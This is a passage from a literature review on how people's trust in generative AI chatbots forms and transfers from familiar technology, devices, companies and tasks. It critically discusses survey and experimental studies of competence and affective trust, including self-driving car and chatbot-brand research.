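In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, only competence trust predicted whether people followed the assistant, with a path coefficient of .21. In the payment surveys, by contrast, affective trust seemed to matter more, but those surveys measured intentions and this experiment measured a decision. The experiment also measured trust after the decision, so people may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just followed it. The two trust scores correlated at about .77, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. Reliance also doesn't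 always come from trust. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly followed the assistant more, even though they had less competence trust in it.

The study controlled for how often participants used chatbots. More frequent users had more trust in this unfamiliar assistant, and the coefficient was almost the same for affective trust (.247) and competence trust (.250). Trust in familiar chatbots may have carried over to the new one by both routes, or trusting people may use chatbots more.

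The clearest evidence that the two routes are separate comes from *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), which varied a robot's competence and attentiveness independently and interviewed 80 participants. Among participants who met a competent robot, 72% described high competence trust when it was attentive and 68% when it was inattentive. Among those who met an attentive robot, 81% described high affective trust when it was competent and 79% when it was incompetent. Each kind of trust was therefore common when the robot had the matching trait, whether or not it had the other. But the paper's subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", suggests that the routes overlap somewhat, with attentiveness making up for mistakes.

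In both 2026 chatbot experiments, people rated their trust after a conversation, when they had already seen how the system performed. To study initial trust, researchers would have to give people cues such as a record of accuracy or a friendly introduction, then ask about trust before the first exchange. Competence may matter less at that stage, because a person who hasn't seen any answers has less to judge it by.

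### From everyday tasks to emotional support

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) found in *Generative Confidants* that people grew comfortable confiding in a chatbot gradually, which suggests that affective trust may not pass easily from familiar technology to generative AI. They followed 24 people who used systems such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week, collecting 92 diary entries and 75 chat transcripts and interviewing every participant.

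Half of the participants recalled how they had felt about AI before they used it much for this purpose. Some had been sceptical, and one had seen no point in sharing feelings with a robot. Others thought AI was here to stay and decided to get used to it. Nine described starting with other tasks and drifting into personal subjects, in one case "accidentally" and in another almost as a joke. Eleven said they came to trust the content by checking it, for example against its references or what a doctor had told them. Eleven also described habitual use and a growing closeness, which the researchers place in the later stages.

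These users often found the chatbot useful before they felt emotionally close to it. This resembles McAllister's view that competence-based trust between colleagues provides a foundation for affect-based trust. Their trust often came from using the same chatbot for a different task. Some participants compared AI to older technology, and one called it "Google but times 100", but this describes how they understood the system and doesn't show that their trust in Google had carried over.

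The interviews don't show how common this path is. Participants recalled attitudes from months or years earlier, and the researchers recruited only frequent users, so people who tried confiding in a chatbot and disliked it are missing. Someone who downloads a companion app may also start with feeling and never test the app's competence.

Volpato and colleagues also warn that attachment can look like affective trust. A person may miss a chatbot's old personality after an update and still doubt its advice. Familiarity raises a similar problem, since people can feel comfortable with a system without having weighed the risks of depending on it. A questionnaire that asks only whether someone feels comfortable would give all of these people a high score for affective trust, including those who wouldn't act on the chatbot's advice.

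## The internet, devices and earlier applications as sources of trust in generative AI

The translator reaches the chatbot over the internet, on her own phone, through an app with a text box much like a search page's. Sun and colleagues sort such sources of trust into three layers: infrastructure, devices and applications. They call generative AI a "meta-application" because it runs on infrastructure and devices that people already use and combines the abilities of many older programs. A chatbot could therefore inherit both trust and distrust from several sources at once.

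### What each layer could contribute

Infrastructure is the underlying technology that other technology depends on, such as networks, cloud servers and data security. People who trust it expect it to keep running and to keep their information safe. Sun and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people notice infrastructure mainly when it breaks down, and later work comparing it to a home, where people feel settled among familiar equipment.

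App reviews fit the idea that people notice infrastructure when it fails. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) used software to sort 17,012 English-language reviews of six apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, by topic and tone. Of the reviews about server reliability, 83% were negative. But few people write a review to report that the servers worked, so we can learn little from this figure about how much trust a reliable network adds.

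Competence trust should matter most for infrastructure, because staying online and protecting data are matters of reliability. But "trust in the internet" can mean several things. The translator may trust the internet to carry a bank transfer and still doubt most of what she reads there. Trusting its security gives her a reason to type her income into a chatbot, but she also has a reason to distrust the answer, since chatbots learn largely from text on the web. A survey that asked only whether she trusts the internet would not separate her trust in its security from her doubts about its content.

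Sun and colleagues also count the algorithms behind large language models as infrastructure. A new user can't transfer trust from these algorithms, because they are the unfamiliar part of the chatbot. Since all chatbots depend on much the same internet, trust in the internet might explain why some people are more willing than others to try a chatbot, but not why they choose one company's chatbot over another's.

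People trust a phone to work and to protect their privacy. Sun and colleagues put more weight on attachment, since people own their devices and associate them with memories. They also distinguish a device's physical presence, such as its size and texture, from its social presence, or cues that feel like contact with a person. A robot's touch is one such cue, though it can reduce trust if it feels invasive. A chatbot has no body, so they suggest emoji and tone could play a similar role.

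Trust that comes from a device should therefore rest mainly on feeling. But the research they cite on this point is about nostalgia, ownership and robots, and it doesn't test whether trust in a phone carries over to software on it. There is some reason to doubt that much would. The translator's phone runs both her banking app and a game full of misleading advertisements, so a chatbot's presence on it is little evidence of how accurate the chatbot is on tax law. An assistant that came with the phone and opens when she holds down a button is more closely tied to it and might inherit more of her trust.

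People trust an application to do a particular task, as when they trust a search engine to find pages or a map to find the way. They take their cues from features of the interface and output, such as a search box, links under an answer or a familiar assistant's voice.

A chatbot can do the work of many older programs, so people can compare it with several of them. The translator's search engine has worked well for her, but she has spent years correcting the mistakes of translation software, and the help bot on her phone company's website has never solved a problem for her. Her initial trust in the chatbot may depend on which of these it reminds her of. Links under its answers should remind her of the search engine, while a cheerful greeting might remind her of the help bot.

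For factual questions, competence should matter more than feeling at this layer. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that university students' trust in ChatGPT was more closely related to functional and ethical qualities, such as expertise and predictability, than to how human it seemed. The balance may differ for a talkative voice assistant. In *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, Tripp, McKnight and Lankton (2011) predicted that the kind of beliefs people hold about other people would matter more for human-like technology, and that beliefs about how well a system works would matter more for less human-like technology. They compared Facebook, which they rated high in humanness, with a recommendation agent and the database program Microsoft Access. If they are right, trust in a chatbot with a personality might depend more on people's feelings about an assistant they used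 to talk to than on that assistant's record of setting alarms correctly.

The layers may also work in sequence. Sun and colleagues describe trust in infrastructure as a foundation for trust in devices and applications, so trust in the internet might affect trust in a chatbot only through trust in the search engine. Suppose that each extra standard deviation of trust in the internet raises trust in the search engine by 0.5 standard deviations, and each extra standard deviation of trust in the search engine raises trust in the chatbot by 0.4. An extra standard deviation of trust in the internet then raises trust in the chatbot by only 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4). A study that held trust in the search engine constant would find no effect of trust in the internet, even though that trust raises trust in the chatbot indirectly.

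### McKnight's layers

Sun and colleagues relate their scheme to a model by the information systems researcher Harrison McKnight, which also has three layers but divides trust differently. McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, set out its definitions and an early questionnaire, and McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Trust in a specific technology*, published a tested version. The model runs from a general attitude to technology, through beliefs about a type of technology and the protections around it, to trust in a single product. The middle layer has two parts:

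| Kind of trust | What a person believes | In the translator's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General propensity | Most technology does what it should, and a new product deserves the benefit of the doubt | She tries new apps readily |
| Institution-based: situational normality | Things go well when I use products of this type | She is at ease with search tools and sees the chatbot as one |
| Institution-based: structural assurance | Guarantees, contracts or laws protect me | She thinks she could claim compensation for bad advice |
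| Trust in a specific technology | This product is reliable, has the functions I need and provides help when I'm stuck | She expects this chatbot to get the rent rule right |

Situational normality comes closest to trust transfer. McKnight and his co-authors give the example of someone who is used to spreadsheets and so feels comfortable with a new spreadsheet program. This is much like categorisation, so it increases the translator's trust in the chatbot only if the translator sees the chatbot as a kind of search tool.

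In McKnight's model, a person's general propensity to trust technology raises both institution-based trust and trust in the specific product. This effect is not a transfer of trust from one technology to another, so a study of transfer has to control for propensity.

It also matters whether a study measures people's disposition toward technology or toward other people. In Sun and colleagues' survey, trust in AI correlated at .40 with technology readiness, a measure of how optimistic, innovative or uneasy people are about technology, but at only .12 with trust in strangers and in people generally. Controlling for trust in other people would therefore leave most of the confounding in place.

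A familiar technology with a good reputation may not add much trust in a new one if people don't notice and understand the connection. McKnight, Liu and Pentland (2020), in *Trust Change in Information Technology Products*, studied how educated young adults' trust in a technology product changes when they first come across news about it. Trust changed with how much attention they paid to the news and how well they made sense of it, among other things. Most of their perceptions of the technology, including its reputation, did not predict the change. This is one of the few studies in this report of people who had not yet used the product, though it did not cover trust in another technology.

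### The Human-AI Trust Scale

Sun and colleagues collected their own data in two surveys, which they used to build the Human-AI Trust Scale. They began with 72 statements about AI, 63 from older questionnaires and nine from interviews and focus groups. In the first survey, 1,546 people (759 in China and 787 in the United States) rated the statements. The researchers looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and cut the list to 22. They then tested the shorter list on 1,426 other people (700 in China and 726 in the United States).

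The 22 statements formed four factors: affective trust, such as seeing AI as a close friend; competence trust, such as finding it reliable; benevolence and integrity, such as expecting that AI wouldn't think one's worries are silly; and perceived risk, such as thinking that AI is deceptive.

Affective and competence trust correlated at .59, so they shared about 35% of their variation (.59 squared). They were more clearly separated than in Shang and colleagues' scale or the mobile payment survey. This supports the view that people can tell the two kinds of trust apart, at least in AI they already use.

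This may be partly because the affective statements are so strong. Another of them describes the chatbot as a part of the respondent, and someone can easily find a chatbot competent without agreeing with that. People who have never used a chatbot could hardly agree with it or call the chatbot a close friend, even if a familiar logo put them at ease. The scale may therefore not capture the mild comfort that people could carry over from a familiar product to a new one. How often people used generative AI was also more strongly related to affective trust than to competence trust. We would expect this if closeness mostly grows with use, though people who feel close to a chatbot may also use it more.

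The researchers then ran a latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. They settled on six profiles in the second sample and found similar ones in the first:

| Profile | Share of second sample | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-Spectrum Low-Risk Trusters | 53.7% | High trust of every kind, low perceived risk |
| Moderate Trusters | 24.7% | Moderate on all four factors |
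| Uncertain Distrusters | 7.4% | Middling competence trust, low affective trust, low benevolence and integrity |
| Rational Trusters | 6.0% | High competence trust, high benevolence and integrity, low affective trust, low perceived risk |
| Full-Spectrum Distrusters | 4.6% | Low trust of every kind, high perceived risk |
| Full-Spectrum High-Risk Trusters | 3.7% | High trust of every kind, high perceived risk |

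The shares come from online survey participants who had all used generative AI, and could be quite different in the wider public. The patterns across profiles are more informative than the shares. Rational Trusters think AI is capable without feeling close to it, but no profile combines high affective trust with low competence trust. This fits the accounts of Volpato and colleagues' participants, many of whom found a chatbot useful before they confided in it.

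The paper also reports how membership differed between the two countries, but its odds ratios conflict with its discussion of them, so they can't support a conclusion about national differences.

### Does low institutional trust block trust in a system?

Sun and colleagues infer from the profiles that low institutional trust consistently keeps people from trusting a specific technology. Their example is the Full-Spectrum Distrusters, who score low on benevolence and integrity and also on competence trust and affective trust. The researchers suggest that people who see little benevolence or integrity have few positive cues to carry over to a new system.

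This inference depends on treating benevolence and integrity as a measure of institutional trust, which the statements don't support. They cover whether AI would keep a confidence, listen, or avoid criticising the user in front of others, and none mentions laws, guarantees or the companies responsible. McKnight's questionnaire does cover such things, for example whether product guarantees make people feel all right about using database software. His model also replaces benevolence and integrity with a product's helpfulness and reliability, and places these in trust in a specific technology, which is the layer that Sun and colleagues think institutional trust controls.

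*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also gives little support to the institutional reading. In its survey of 934 people, statements about AI's integrity grouped mainly with statements about its competence instead of forming their own factor. The researchers also interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school, whose worries about privacy, copyright and accountability were mostly about developers, platforms and regulation. So people do have institutional concerns about AI, but questions about whether a chatbot is honest or kind may not measure them.

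Even if we accept the measure, the profiles don't show that low institutional trust consistently prevents trust. Uncertain Distrusters also score low on benevolence and integrity, but their competence trust is middling. They and the Full-Spectrum Distrusters make up 12.0% of the sample, and about six in ten people in the combined group are Uncertain Distrusters. Low scores on benevolence and integrity might still limit trust, since neither group has high competence trust. But benevolence and integrity correlated with competence trust at .66, so we would expect few people to score low on one and high on the other even without any effect between them. Someone who has had several bad answers from a chatbot might also give it low scores on everything.

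Some people's institutional concerns seem to affect their trust in AI systems. One of Lai and colleagues' interviewees distrusted generative AI in general because it was trained on artists' work without permission. In an exploratory part of their analysis, Hossain and colleagues found that some reviewers of DeepSeek raised concerns about data privacy and the app's Chinese origin. Their concerns presumably hadn't stopped them from installing the app, though they may have been careful about what they typed.

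The surveys can't test trust transfer either, because they didn't measure trust in the internet, phones or search engines. The researchers say that transfer between the dimensions of trust needs further testing.

### Trust in the internet and in public administration

*Trust transfer in the continued usage of public e-services* (Belanche, Casaló and colleagues, 2014) did measure two of the broader sources, trust in the internet and trust in the public administration. The study found that people who trusted either one more also trusted the online public service more, which made them more willing to keep using it.

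When the translator files her tax return online, for example, she depends on the internet to carry the form safely and on the tax office to handle it properly. She may trust one and not the other. A chatbot also reaches her through the internet but comes from a company, and trust in AI companies raises separate problems.

Distrust of the administration could lower trust in the service without blocking it. Suppose trust in the service is 0.3 × trust in the internet + 0.4 × trust in the administration, with invented coefficients and everything measured in standard deviations from the average. Someone one standard deviation below average in trust in the administration but one above in trust in the internet would have nearly average trust in the service (0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1), because her trust in the internet would offset most of her distrust of the administration. If that distrust blocked trust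 in the service, her trust in the service would stay low however much she trusted the internet. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test whether trust in the internet matters less among people who distrust the administration.

Belanche and colleagues measured trust in the internet separately from trust in the service, so their results are better evidence than the Human-AI Trust Scale that trust in infrastructure matters. But because they studied continued use, their results don't establish that trust in the internet came first, or that it would help with a service people had never tried.

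### Search engines and voice assistants

No published study seems to measure people's trust in a search engine or voice assistant before they first use a chatbot and then test whether that trust predicts their trust in the chatbot. Evidence that trust transfers between applications comes from studies of older technology, such as Cao and colleagues' survey on online and mobile payment.

Recent surveys about generative AI mostly focus on the AI itself. In *Understanding Trust in GenAI*, Bilal, Öörni and Mezei (2026) drew on McKnight's earlier work and asked 262 people, mainly in Sweden, Finland and the United Kingdom, to judge an AI response to an academic task. Trust was higher among people who found the AI more reliable and its explanation better. The survey covered participants' experience with AI but not their trust in older technology. Lai and colleagues recorded how long people had used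 the internet, 15 years on average, but only as a control variable. Years of use are a poor measure of trust, since people can become more suspicious of the internet the longer they use it.

The closest evidence on search comes from an experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search*. Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. All the answers came from Google's AI search feature. One group saw them labelled as AI-generated. Another saw the same text formatted as an ordinary Google result and read that AI had not created it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

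The ordinary results scored only 0.043 points higher on the seven-point scale, and even this small gap is doubtful. Each person rated nine answers, but the standard errors treated the ratings as independent, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is. When the researchers checked their results by reshuffling people between groups, this was the only one that did not remain significant. The gap in willingness to share the answer with a friend was larger, at 0.141 points, and remained significant.

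We would expect this if people's trust in Google's ordinary results carried over almost completely to its AI answers, or if people ignored the label and judged the text. Li and Aral did not ask how much each person trusted Google, or compare its AI answers with the same answers from an unknown company. Either step would have helped to separate the two explanations. They also measured whether people believed an answer, which is easier than relying on it to fill in a tax return.

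Some participants read an explanation adapted from Google's description of its AI search. They read that Google had trained the system for search tasks, that high-quality web results supported its output, and that human raters helped to check its quality. The explanation also listed weaknesses, such as bias and misinterpretation. It made no difference to trust on average, but it raised trust among the participants who had never used generative AI, about 15% of the total.

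The explanation gave people who had never used the AI a reason to think that what made ordinary search reliable also applied to it, which is how the competence route should work. Regular users may have needed the explanation less because they had already formed an opinion. But the explanation covered several points, so we can't tell whether the connection to search made the difference. The comparison was also one of many between subgroups, and it included only about 125 never-users who read the explanation and 122 who did not. It would be worth repeating with a larger group and two versions of the explanation, one that mentions the search engine and one that doesn't.

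Familiar features of search pages can also raise trust when they shouldn't. Adding reference links to the AI answers raised trust by 0.091 points, and the increase was about the same when some of the links were broken, invalid or invented. This isn't clear evidence that trust carries over from search. People may have learned from years of searching that links lead to evidence, but links would also reassure someone who had never used a search engine and valued the chance to check.

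Researchers studying how trust transfers from search to AI may soon have trouble finding people who see the two as separate. In late 2024, Li and Aral ran thousands of real search queries through Google and found AI answers for 42% of those they ran as if from the United States. *Personality over Precision* (2025) describes Google adding generative AI to search and ChatGPT adding web search. When an AI answer appears at the top of a search page, people may judge it as part of the search engine and never form an initial opinion of it as a new system.

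Voice assistants may offer a better opportunity to study how trust carries over. Before a company replaces an older assistant with a generative one, users could rate their trust in the old assistant, their phone and the internet. They could then rate their trust in the new assistant before they first speak to it.

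## Trust in the maker and trust in the technology

A self-driving car combines a product that people have used for years with a technology that many of them know only from voice assistants and film recommendations. Two companies may stand behind it, as when the truck maker Daimler formed a partnership with Waymo, a self-driving company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Someone who has never ridden in such a vehicle could draw on four sources of trust:

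| | Older product | Earlier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Ordinary cars, with their brakes and steering | Voice assistants and recommendation systems |
| Company | The carmaker | The AI company |

If the maker of the translator's phone licensed the chatbot from an AI company, she too can judge it by her phone, the AI she has used before and the two companies, though she may know one of them only from the news.

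Trust in a company, unlike trust in a technology, includes beliefs about its motives, such as whether it keeps its promises. Renner, Lins and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether both kinds of trust carry over to self-driving cars. They were unsure whether trust in AI technology could carry over, because trust transfers from something familiar and few people know how AI works. But many people know Google or Amazon, so trust in an AI company might carry over even if trust in the technology didn't.

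### The company-car survey

Renner and colleagues recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They removed 31 who failed attention checks and 22 who rushed, leaving 379. About a third were women, and the average age was 30.

Participants first read examples of AI. They then thought of a trustworthy AI company whose technology they knew and liked, either naming one or picking from a list that included Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. They rated their trust in the company and in its technology. They did the same for a carmaker and its cars. They next read an unrelated text with a hidden link to click, which checked their attention and separated the two sets of questions.

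Participants then imagined that their employer was giving them a company car as part of their salary. They could choose an ordinary car or a self-driving one that would take full control on the highway. The researchers told them that an AI company and a carmaker had partnered to provide the self-driving car. Participants said how likely they were to choose it, then rated their trust in the car and its provider. Finally, they answered questions about their propensity to trust.

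The researchers estimated one model for combined trust, one for trust in companies and one for trust in technology. These were the path coefficients to trust in the self-driving car or its provider:

| Model | From trust in AI | From trust in vehicles | From propensity to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined trust | .288 | .270 | .302 |
| Companies only | .345 | .270 | .186 |
| Technology only | .264 | .292 | .346 |

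Suppose two people have the same propensity to trust and the same trust in ordinary cars, but one rates the reliability of AI technology 18 points higher on a 100-point scale, which is about one standard deviation. Ratings of the self-driving car's reliability had a standard deviation of about 23 points, so the .264 in the last row predicts that this person will rate the car's reliability about 6 points higher (.264 × 23). The conversion is approximate because it uses a single question from a longer questionnaire.

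Renner and colleagues concluded that neither AI nor vehicles was the dominant source of trust, and the figures support this. In the combined model, the 95% confidence intervals are about .13 to .42 for AI and .13 to .41 for vehicles, so the difference of .018 between the two is too small to show that either is the stronger source.

### Propensity to trust as a rival explanation

In the combined model, propensity to trust was linked to trust in the self-driving car as strongly as trust in AI or trust in vehicles was. It also predicted trust in AI (.421) and trust in vehicles (.303). If we accept the causal directions the model assumes, these indirect links add about .20 (.421 × .288 + .303 × .270) to the direct one, for a total of about .50. A trusting temperament therefore predicts trust in a self-driving car better than trust in AI or trust in vehicles does.

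The model controls for propensity, so temperament can't explain all of the coefficients for AI and vehicles unless the questionnaire measured it badly, but it could still explain part of them. If no trust transferred, temperament correlated at .6 with both trust in AI and trust in the self-driving car, and the questionnaire captured 70% of the variation in temperament, the two kinds of trust would still correlate at about .14 after controlling for the questionnaire score. That is about half the size of the coefficients Renner and colleagues found.

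Enthusiasm for AI is another possible cause. Someone who likes AI in general will probably trust both her voice assistant and a self-driving car, even if her experience with the assistant doesn't affect her opinion of the car. The researchers asked participants whether they found AI exciting and good for society, but used the answers only to predict whether people would choose the car, not whether they would trust it.

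Participants were told to think of a trustworthy company, which also limits the results. On average, they rated how comfortable they felt depending on their chosen carmaker at 83 out of 100, and on their chosen AI company at 73. With so few distrusted companies in the data, the survey can't show whether distrust carries over. The instruction probably also narrowed the spread of the scores, which tends to weaken correlations, so the links might be stronger among people who rate companies they didn't choose.

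A more serious problem is that every participant read about the partnership. In Stewart's theory, trust passes from a source to a target only if people see a tie between them. Renner and colleagues neither varied that tie nor measured how strong it seemed to participants, so the coefficients can't show that it made any difference.

### Separating the company from its technology

Participants hardly distinguished between trusting a company and trusting its technology. The researchers checked this with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which compares how strongly answers correlate between two questionnaires with how strongly they correlate within each one. A ratio near 1 means people answer the two questionnaires as if they were one. Researchers usually want it below .85, but for trust in the company and trust in the technology it was higher.

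To avoid putting two nearly identical variables into one equation, they ran the separate models in the table, so no model includes both. We therefore can't tell whether trust in the carmaker adds anything once we know how much someone trusts its cars. The company coefficients may largely repeat the technology coefficients, so the survey gives little support for the view that trust in the company and trust in the technology carry over separately.

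The questions may be why trust in the company and trust in the technology were hard to tell apart. Participants were asked whether they were comfortable depending on the company for a task, or letting it take responsibility for things they couldn't control, and whether the technology was reliable and dependable. A question about what the carmaker would do with records of where people drive might have separated the two better.

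Trust and the intention to choose the car also overlapped, with ratios of about .89. The coefficient of .775 from combined trust to intention therefore links two sets of answers that are hard to tell apart, and it is weak evidence of whether people would actually take the car.

The researchers tried to limit the effect of collecting all the answers in one sitting. They promised anonymity, randomized the order of the questions, and put questions about the sources and the target on different pages. They also used unrelated questions to estimate how much people's general style of answering affected the results. The coefficients changed by less than 0.2, which the researchers found reassuring, but that limit is generous when most of the coefficients are below 0.3.

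In a fourth model, the researchers measured trust in AI technology by whether people found it fair and explainable, instead of with the reliability questions they had also used for the car. The coefficient for AI fell from .264 to .160, while the one for vehicles, which still shared its wording with the car questions, rose from .292 to .377. Fairness may matter less to people choosing a car, but part of the original link between trust in AI and trust in the car may also have come from asking the same questions about both.

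### Which sources people can't do without

In the models above, high trust in one source can make up for low trust in another. With coefficients of .288 and .270, high trust in vehicles would almost exactly offset equally low trust in AI. This may be wrong, because a person with very little trust in AI might refuse to trust the car however much they trust vehicles in general.

Necessary condition analysis is a method for finding sources of this kind. Dul, a management researcher who developed it, compares a necessary condition to the fuel in a car. A full tank doesn't guarantee that the car will run, but the car can't run without fuel, however good the engine is.

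The researcher plots each person as a point, with trust in the source along the bottom and trust in the target up the side. If trust in the source is necessary for trust in the target, the top left corner should be empty, because nobody should have high trust in the target and low trust in the source. The researcher then draws a "ceiling line" along the edge of the empty area and uses the size of that area to measure the effect, as ERIM's guide to the method, *Chapter 5 Data analysis*, explains.

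For example, suppose both scores run from 0 to 100 and the ceiling line rises from 60 where trust in AI is 0 to 100 where trust in AI is 50. Then nobody whose trust in AI is below 25 has trust in the car above 80. The empty triangle above the line covers 1,000 of the plot's 10,000 square units (½ × 50 × 40), which gives an effect size of 0.1. If trust in AI did not limit how high trust in the car could go, points would reach the top of the plot across its full width.

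*Understanding the Necessary Conditions of Multi-Source Trust Transfer in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied this method to self-driving cars. It also reports 432 participants, so it probably uses the same survey. Trust in AI technology and trust in vehicle technology were both necessary. Trust in the carmaker was also necessary, but trust in the other companies was not.

This is consistent with the earlier result, in which the AI company had the larger coefficient (.345 against .270), because a source can raise trust on average without being necessary for it. Some people may trust a self-driving car more because Google helped to build it, while others may trust it because of the carmaker and hardly care who wrote the software.

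The finding about AI companies is the more convincing of the two. To show that a source of trust isn't necessary, it is enough to find people who trust the technology without it. Showing that a source is necessary is harder, because two ratings that rise together for any reason leave the top left corner of the plot fairly empty. People who are generally less trusting would rate both AI and the car low, which would help to produce this pattern even if no trust transferred. If participants had again chosen companies they trusted, few would have distrusted their carmaker, so few could have shown that trust in the carmaker wasn't necessary.

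### What shifts the weight between sources

The balance between sources of trust may also depend on how much of the work the AI does. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Convergence and its Moderating Effect on Multi-Source Trust Transfer* (Renner, Lins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 drivers in Germany, most of whom had already used features such as intelligent lane-keeping or braking assistance. From the interviews, the researchers derived three factors that could change how much each source counts.

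How much trust in ordinary cars and trust in AI each matter may depend on who controls the car. If the driver steers and the AI only keeps the car in its lane, the main worry is a burst tyre or a brake failure, so trust in ordinary cars should matter most. Once the AI drives, people depend on its decisions, and trust in AI should matter more. The visibility of each technology may also play a part. One driver expected to notice the vehicle but probably not the AI behind it, which would leave AI with little influence. The balance could even change during a journey, if the driver steers on city streets and the car takes over on the highway.

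The last is how much each company seems to contribute to the product's value, and here the pattern was reversed. For a car with a few AI features, interviewees gave more weight to the AI company, since it supplied what was new. For a fully self-driving car, they gave more weight to the carmaker, because they assumed the carmaker would by then have learned to build AI or bought a company that could.

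If this holds for other products, the translator's trust in her word processor should matter a lot when the program suggests the end of a sentence, and less when it drafts a whole letter.

The researchers point out that nobody has tested these ideas quantitatively. The interviews lasted 15 minutes on average, and many of the quoted remarks are about who controls the car or how the industry will change. The conclusions about how trust transfers are largely the researchers' own inference. Their account is most useful as a list of things to vary in an experiment, such as whether the same car is described as partly or fully automated.

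### When trust in an AI's creator passes to the AI

*Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) reports four randomised experiments on when people's trust in an AI's creator carries over to the system. Trust carried over more strongly when the creator had more control over the system, and less strongly when the user had more control or the system acted more autonomously.

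These results concern how strongly trust in a company is linked to trust in its chatbot, not how high either is. In an invented example, each extra standard deviation of trust in the company adds 0.5 to trust in the chatbot if the company steers it, but only 0.2 if the user does. User control then lowers the contribution from 0.5 to 0.2 for someone whose trust in the company is one standard deviation above average, and raises it from −0.5 to −0.2 for someone one standard deviation below. A company with a poor reputation might therefore gain by letting people set their own rules for its chatbot, while a widely trusted one could lose some of its advantage.

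*Could more human AI undermine trust*, an article in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, offers one explanation. It argues that when an AI seems to have little capacity to act for itself, people hold its designer responsible, so their trust depends more on the designer. The article adds that people dread betrayal more from something that seems to act for itself. That would lower trust in an autonomous system whether or not people trusted its creator, so researchers need to examine how much people trust a system separately from how much that trust depends on its creator.

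The experiments by Saffarizadeh and colleagues are better evidence of transfer than the company-car survey, where every participant read about the same partnership. In the experiments, the link between trust in the maker and trust in the technology changed with who steered the system, which a trusting temperament doesn't easily explain.

They also help explain the interviews. As a system becomes more autonomous, trust in any company may matter less, and the remaining effect may shift from trust in the AI company to trust in the carmaker. The translator's decision to let a chatbot complete and file her tax return unsupervised may therefore depend less on who made the chatbot than her decision to ask it a question would.

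The organisation that uses an AI can also affect trust in it. Ghasemaghaei (2026), in *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, gave 349 employees a scenario about a hiring decision. When the AI's recommendation contradicted the organisation's stated hiring policy, participants were more likely to feel that the organisation had broken an unwritten promise. Those who felt this way tended to trust the AI's integrity less and rely less on its recommendation. The contradiction did more damage when the policy promised inclusion than when it put performance first. People may therefore have more reason to distrust an AI that ignores an employer's principles if the employer is known for those principles.

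### Tests with chatbot brands

Few studies of chatbots separate trust in the company from trust in the technology, but a chatbot introduced by a German university in late 2024 unintentionally made this nearly possible. It had its own logo and colours but ran by default on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. For *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 students and staff, of whom 116 regularly used both it and ChatGPT. Those 116 trusted the university's chatbot more, had fewer worries about privacy and thought that it made up facts less often. The differences were the same among the 68 who had never switched the university's chatbot to another model.

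People who trusted the university more also trusted its chatbot more, but the researchers found no significant difference between this link and the one between trust in the university and trust in ChatGPT, which the university doesn't make (p = .44). If trust in the university had passed to its chatbot, it should predict trust in that chatbot better than trust in ChatGPT. People who trusted the university more also trusted ChatGPT more, as we would expect if both reflect a general readiness to trust.

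The comparison doesn't rule out transfer. The researchers aimed for 250 people who used both systems but got only 116, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. The university's chatbot was also better for privacy in some respects because it kept conversations out of model training, so users had a good reason to prefer it regardless of what they thought of the university. All of them had already used both chatbots, so the study didn't measure initial trust.

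One way around that problem is to ask users whether they trusted a system before they used it. The questionnaire for *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), on users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China, includes a statement that the respondent already had some trust in DeepSeek's professionalism and reliability before using it. But people who have had good results from a chatbot may wrongly remember trusting it from the start.

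Trust in different AI brands can move in opposite directions. According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States over a year, while Google's Gemini gained six points. General feelings about AI can't explain that difference. Trust in Google might, but so might better answers or more advertising. Google was already a household name before the year began, so familiarity alone may not explain Gemini's gain.

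The best test of initial trust in a chatbot varied the stated country of the maker. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 American adults about a new model from a new company. The model was always GPT-4o, but participants were randomly assigned to hear that it was either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. They rated their trust in it before exchanging any messages, then debated with it for three rounds.

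Before the conversation, people who read that the model was Chinese had less "human-like trust" in it (belief in its benevolence and integrity) but no less "functionality trust" (belief in its competence). The companies were invented, so participants had no experience of them and must have drawn on what they thought of the country or its technology firms. This is good evidence that a cue about a chatbot's origin can change initial trust, and that it can affect beliefs about intentions without affecting beliefs about competence. It is weaker evidence that trust transfers from a particular maker. To test that, the researchers would have needed to ask participants how far they trusted Chinese and American companies, and check whether the label mattered most to those who trusted one much more than the other.

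The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, either on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Despite the lower trust, the "Chinese" model moved opinions towards its position about as far as the "American" one did. People who doubt a company's intentions may still believe what its chatbot tells them, at least when the subject has no obvious connection to the company's interests.

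## How task similarity changes transfer: the robot and car experiments

Sun and colleagues cite an experiment with a household robot and a simulated self-driving car to support the claim that trust carries over more strongly between similar tasks. *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks* (Soh, Shu and colleagues, 2018) examines how watching a robot do one task changes people's trust in its ability to do others. A later, longer journal version also builds mathematical models from the results.

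Here the source and the target are two tasks for the same machine. The translator would be in a similar position if she watched the chatbot answer two tax questions correctly, then had to decide whether to trust it with a third, or with a letter to her landlord.

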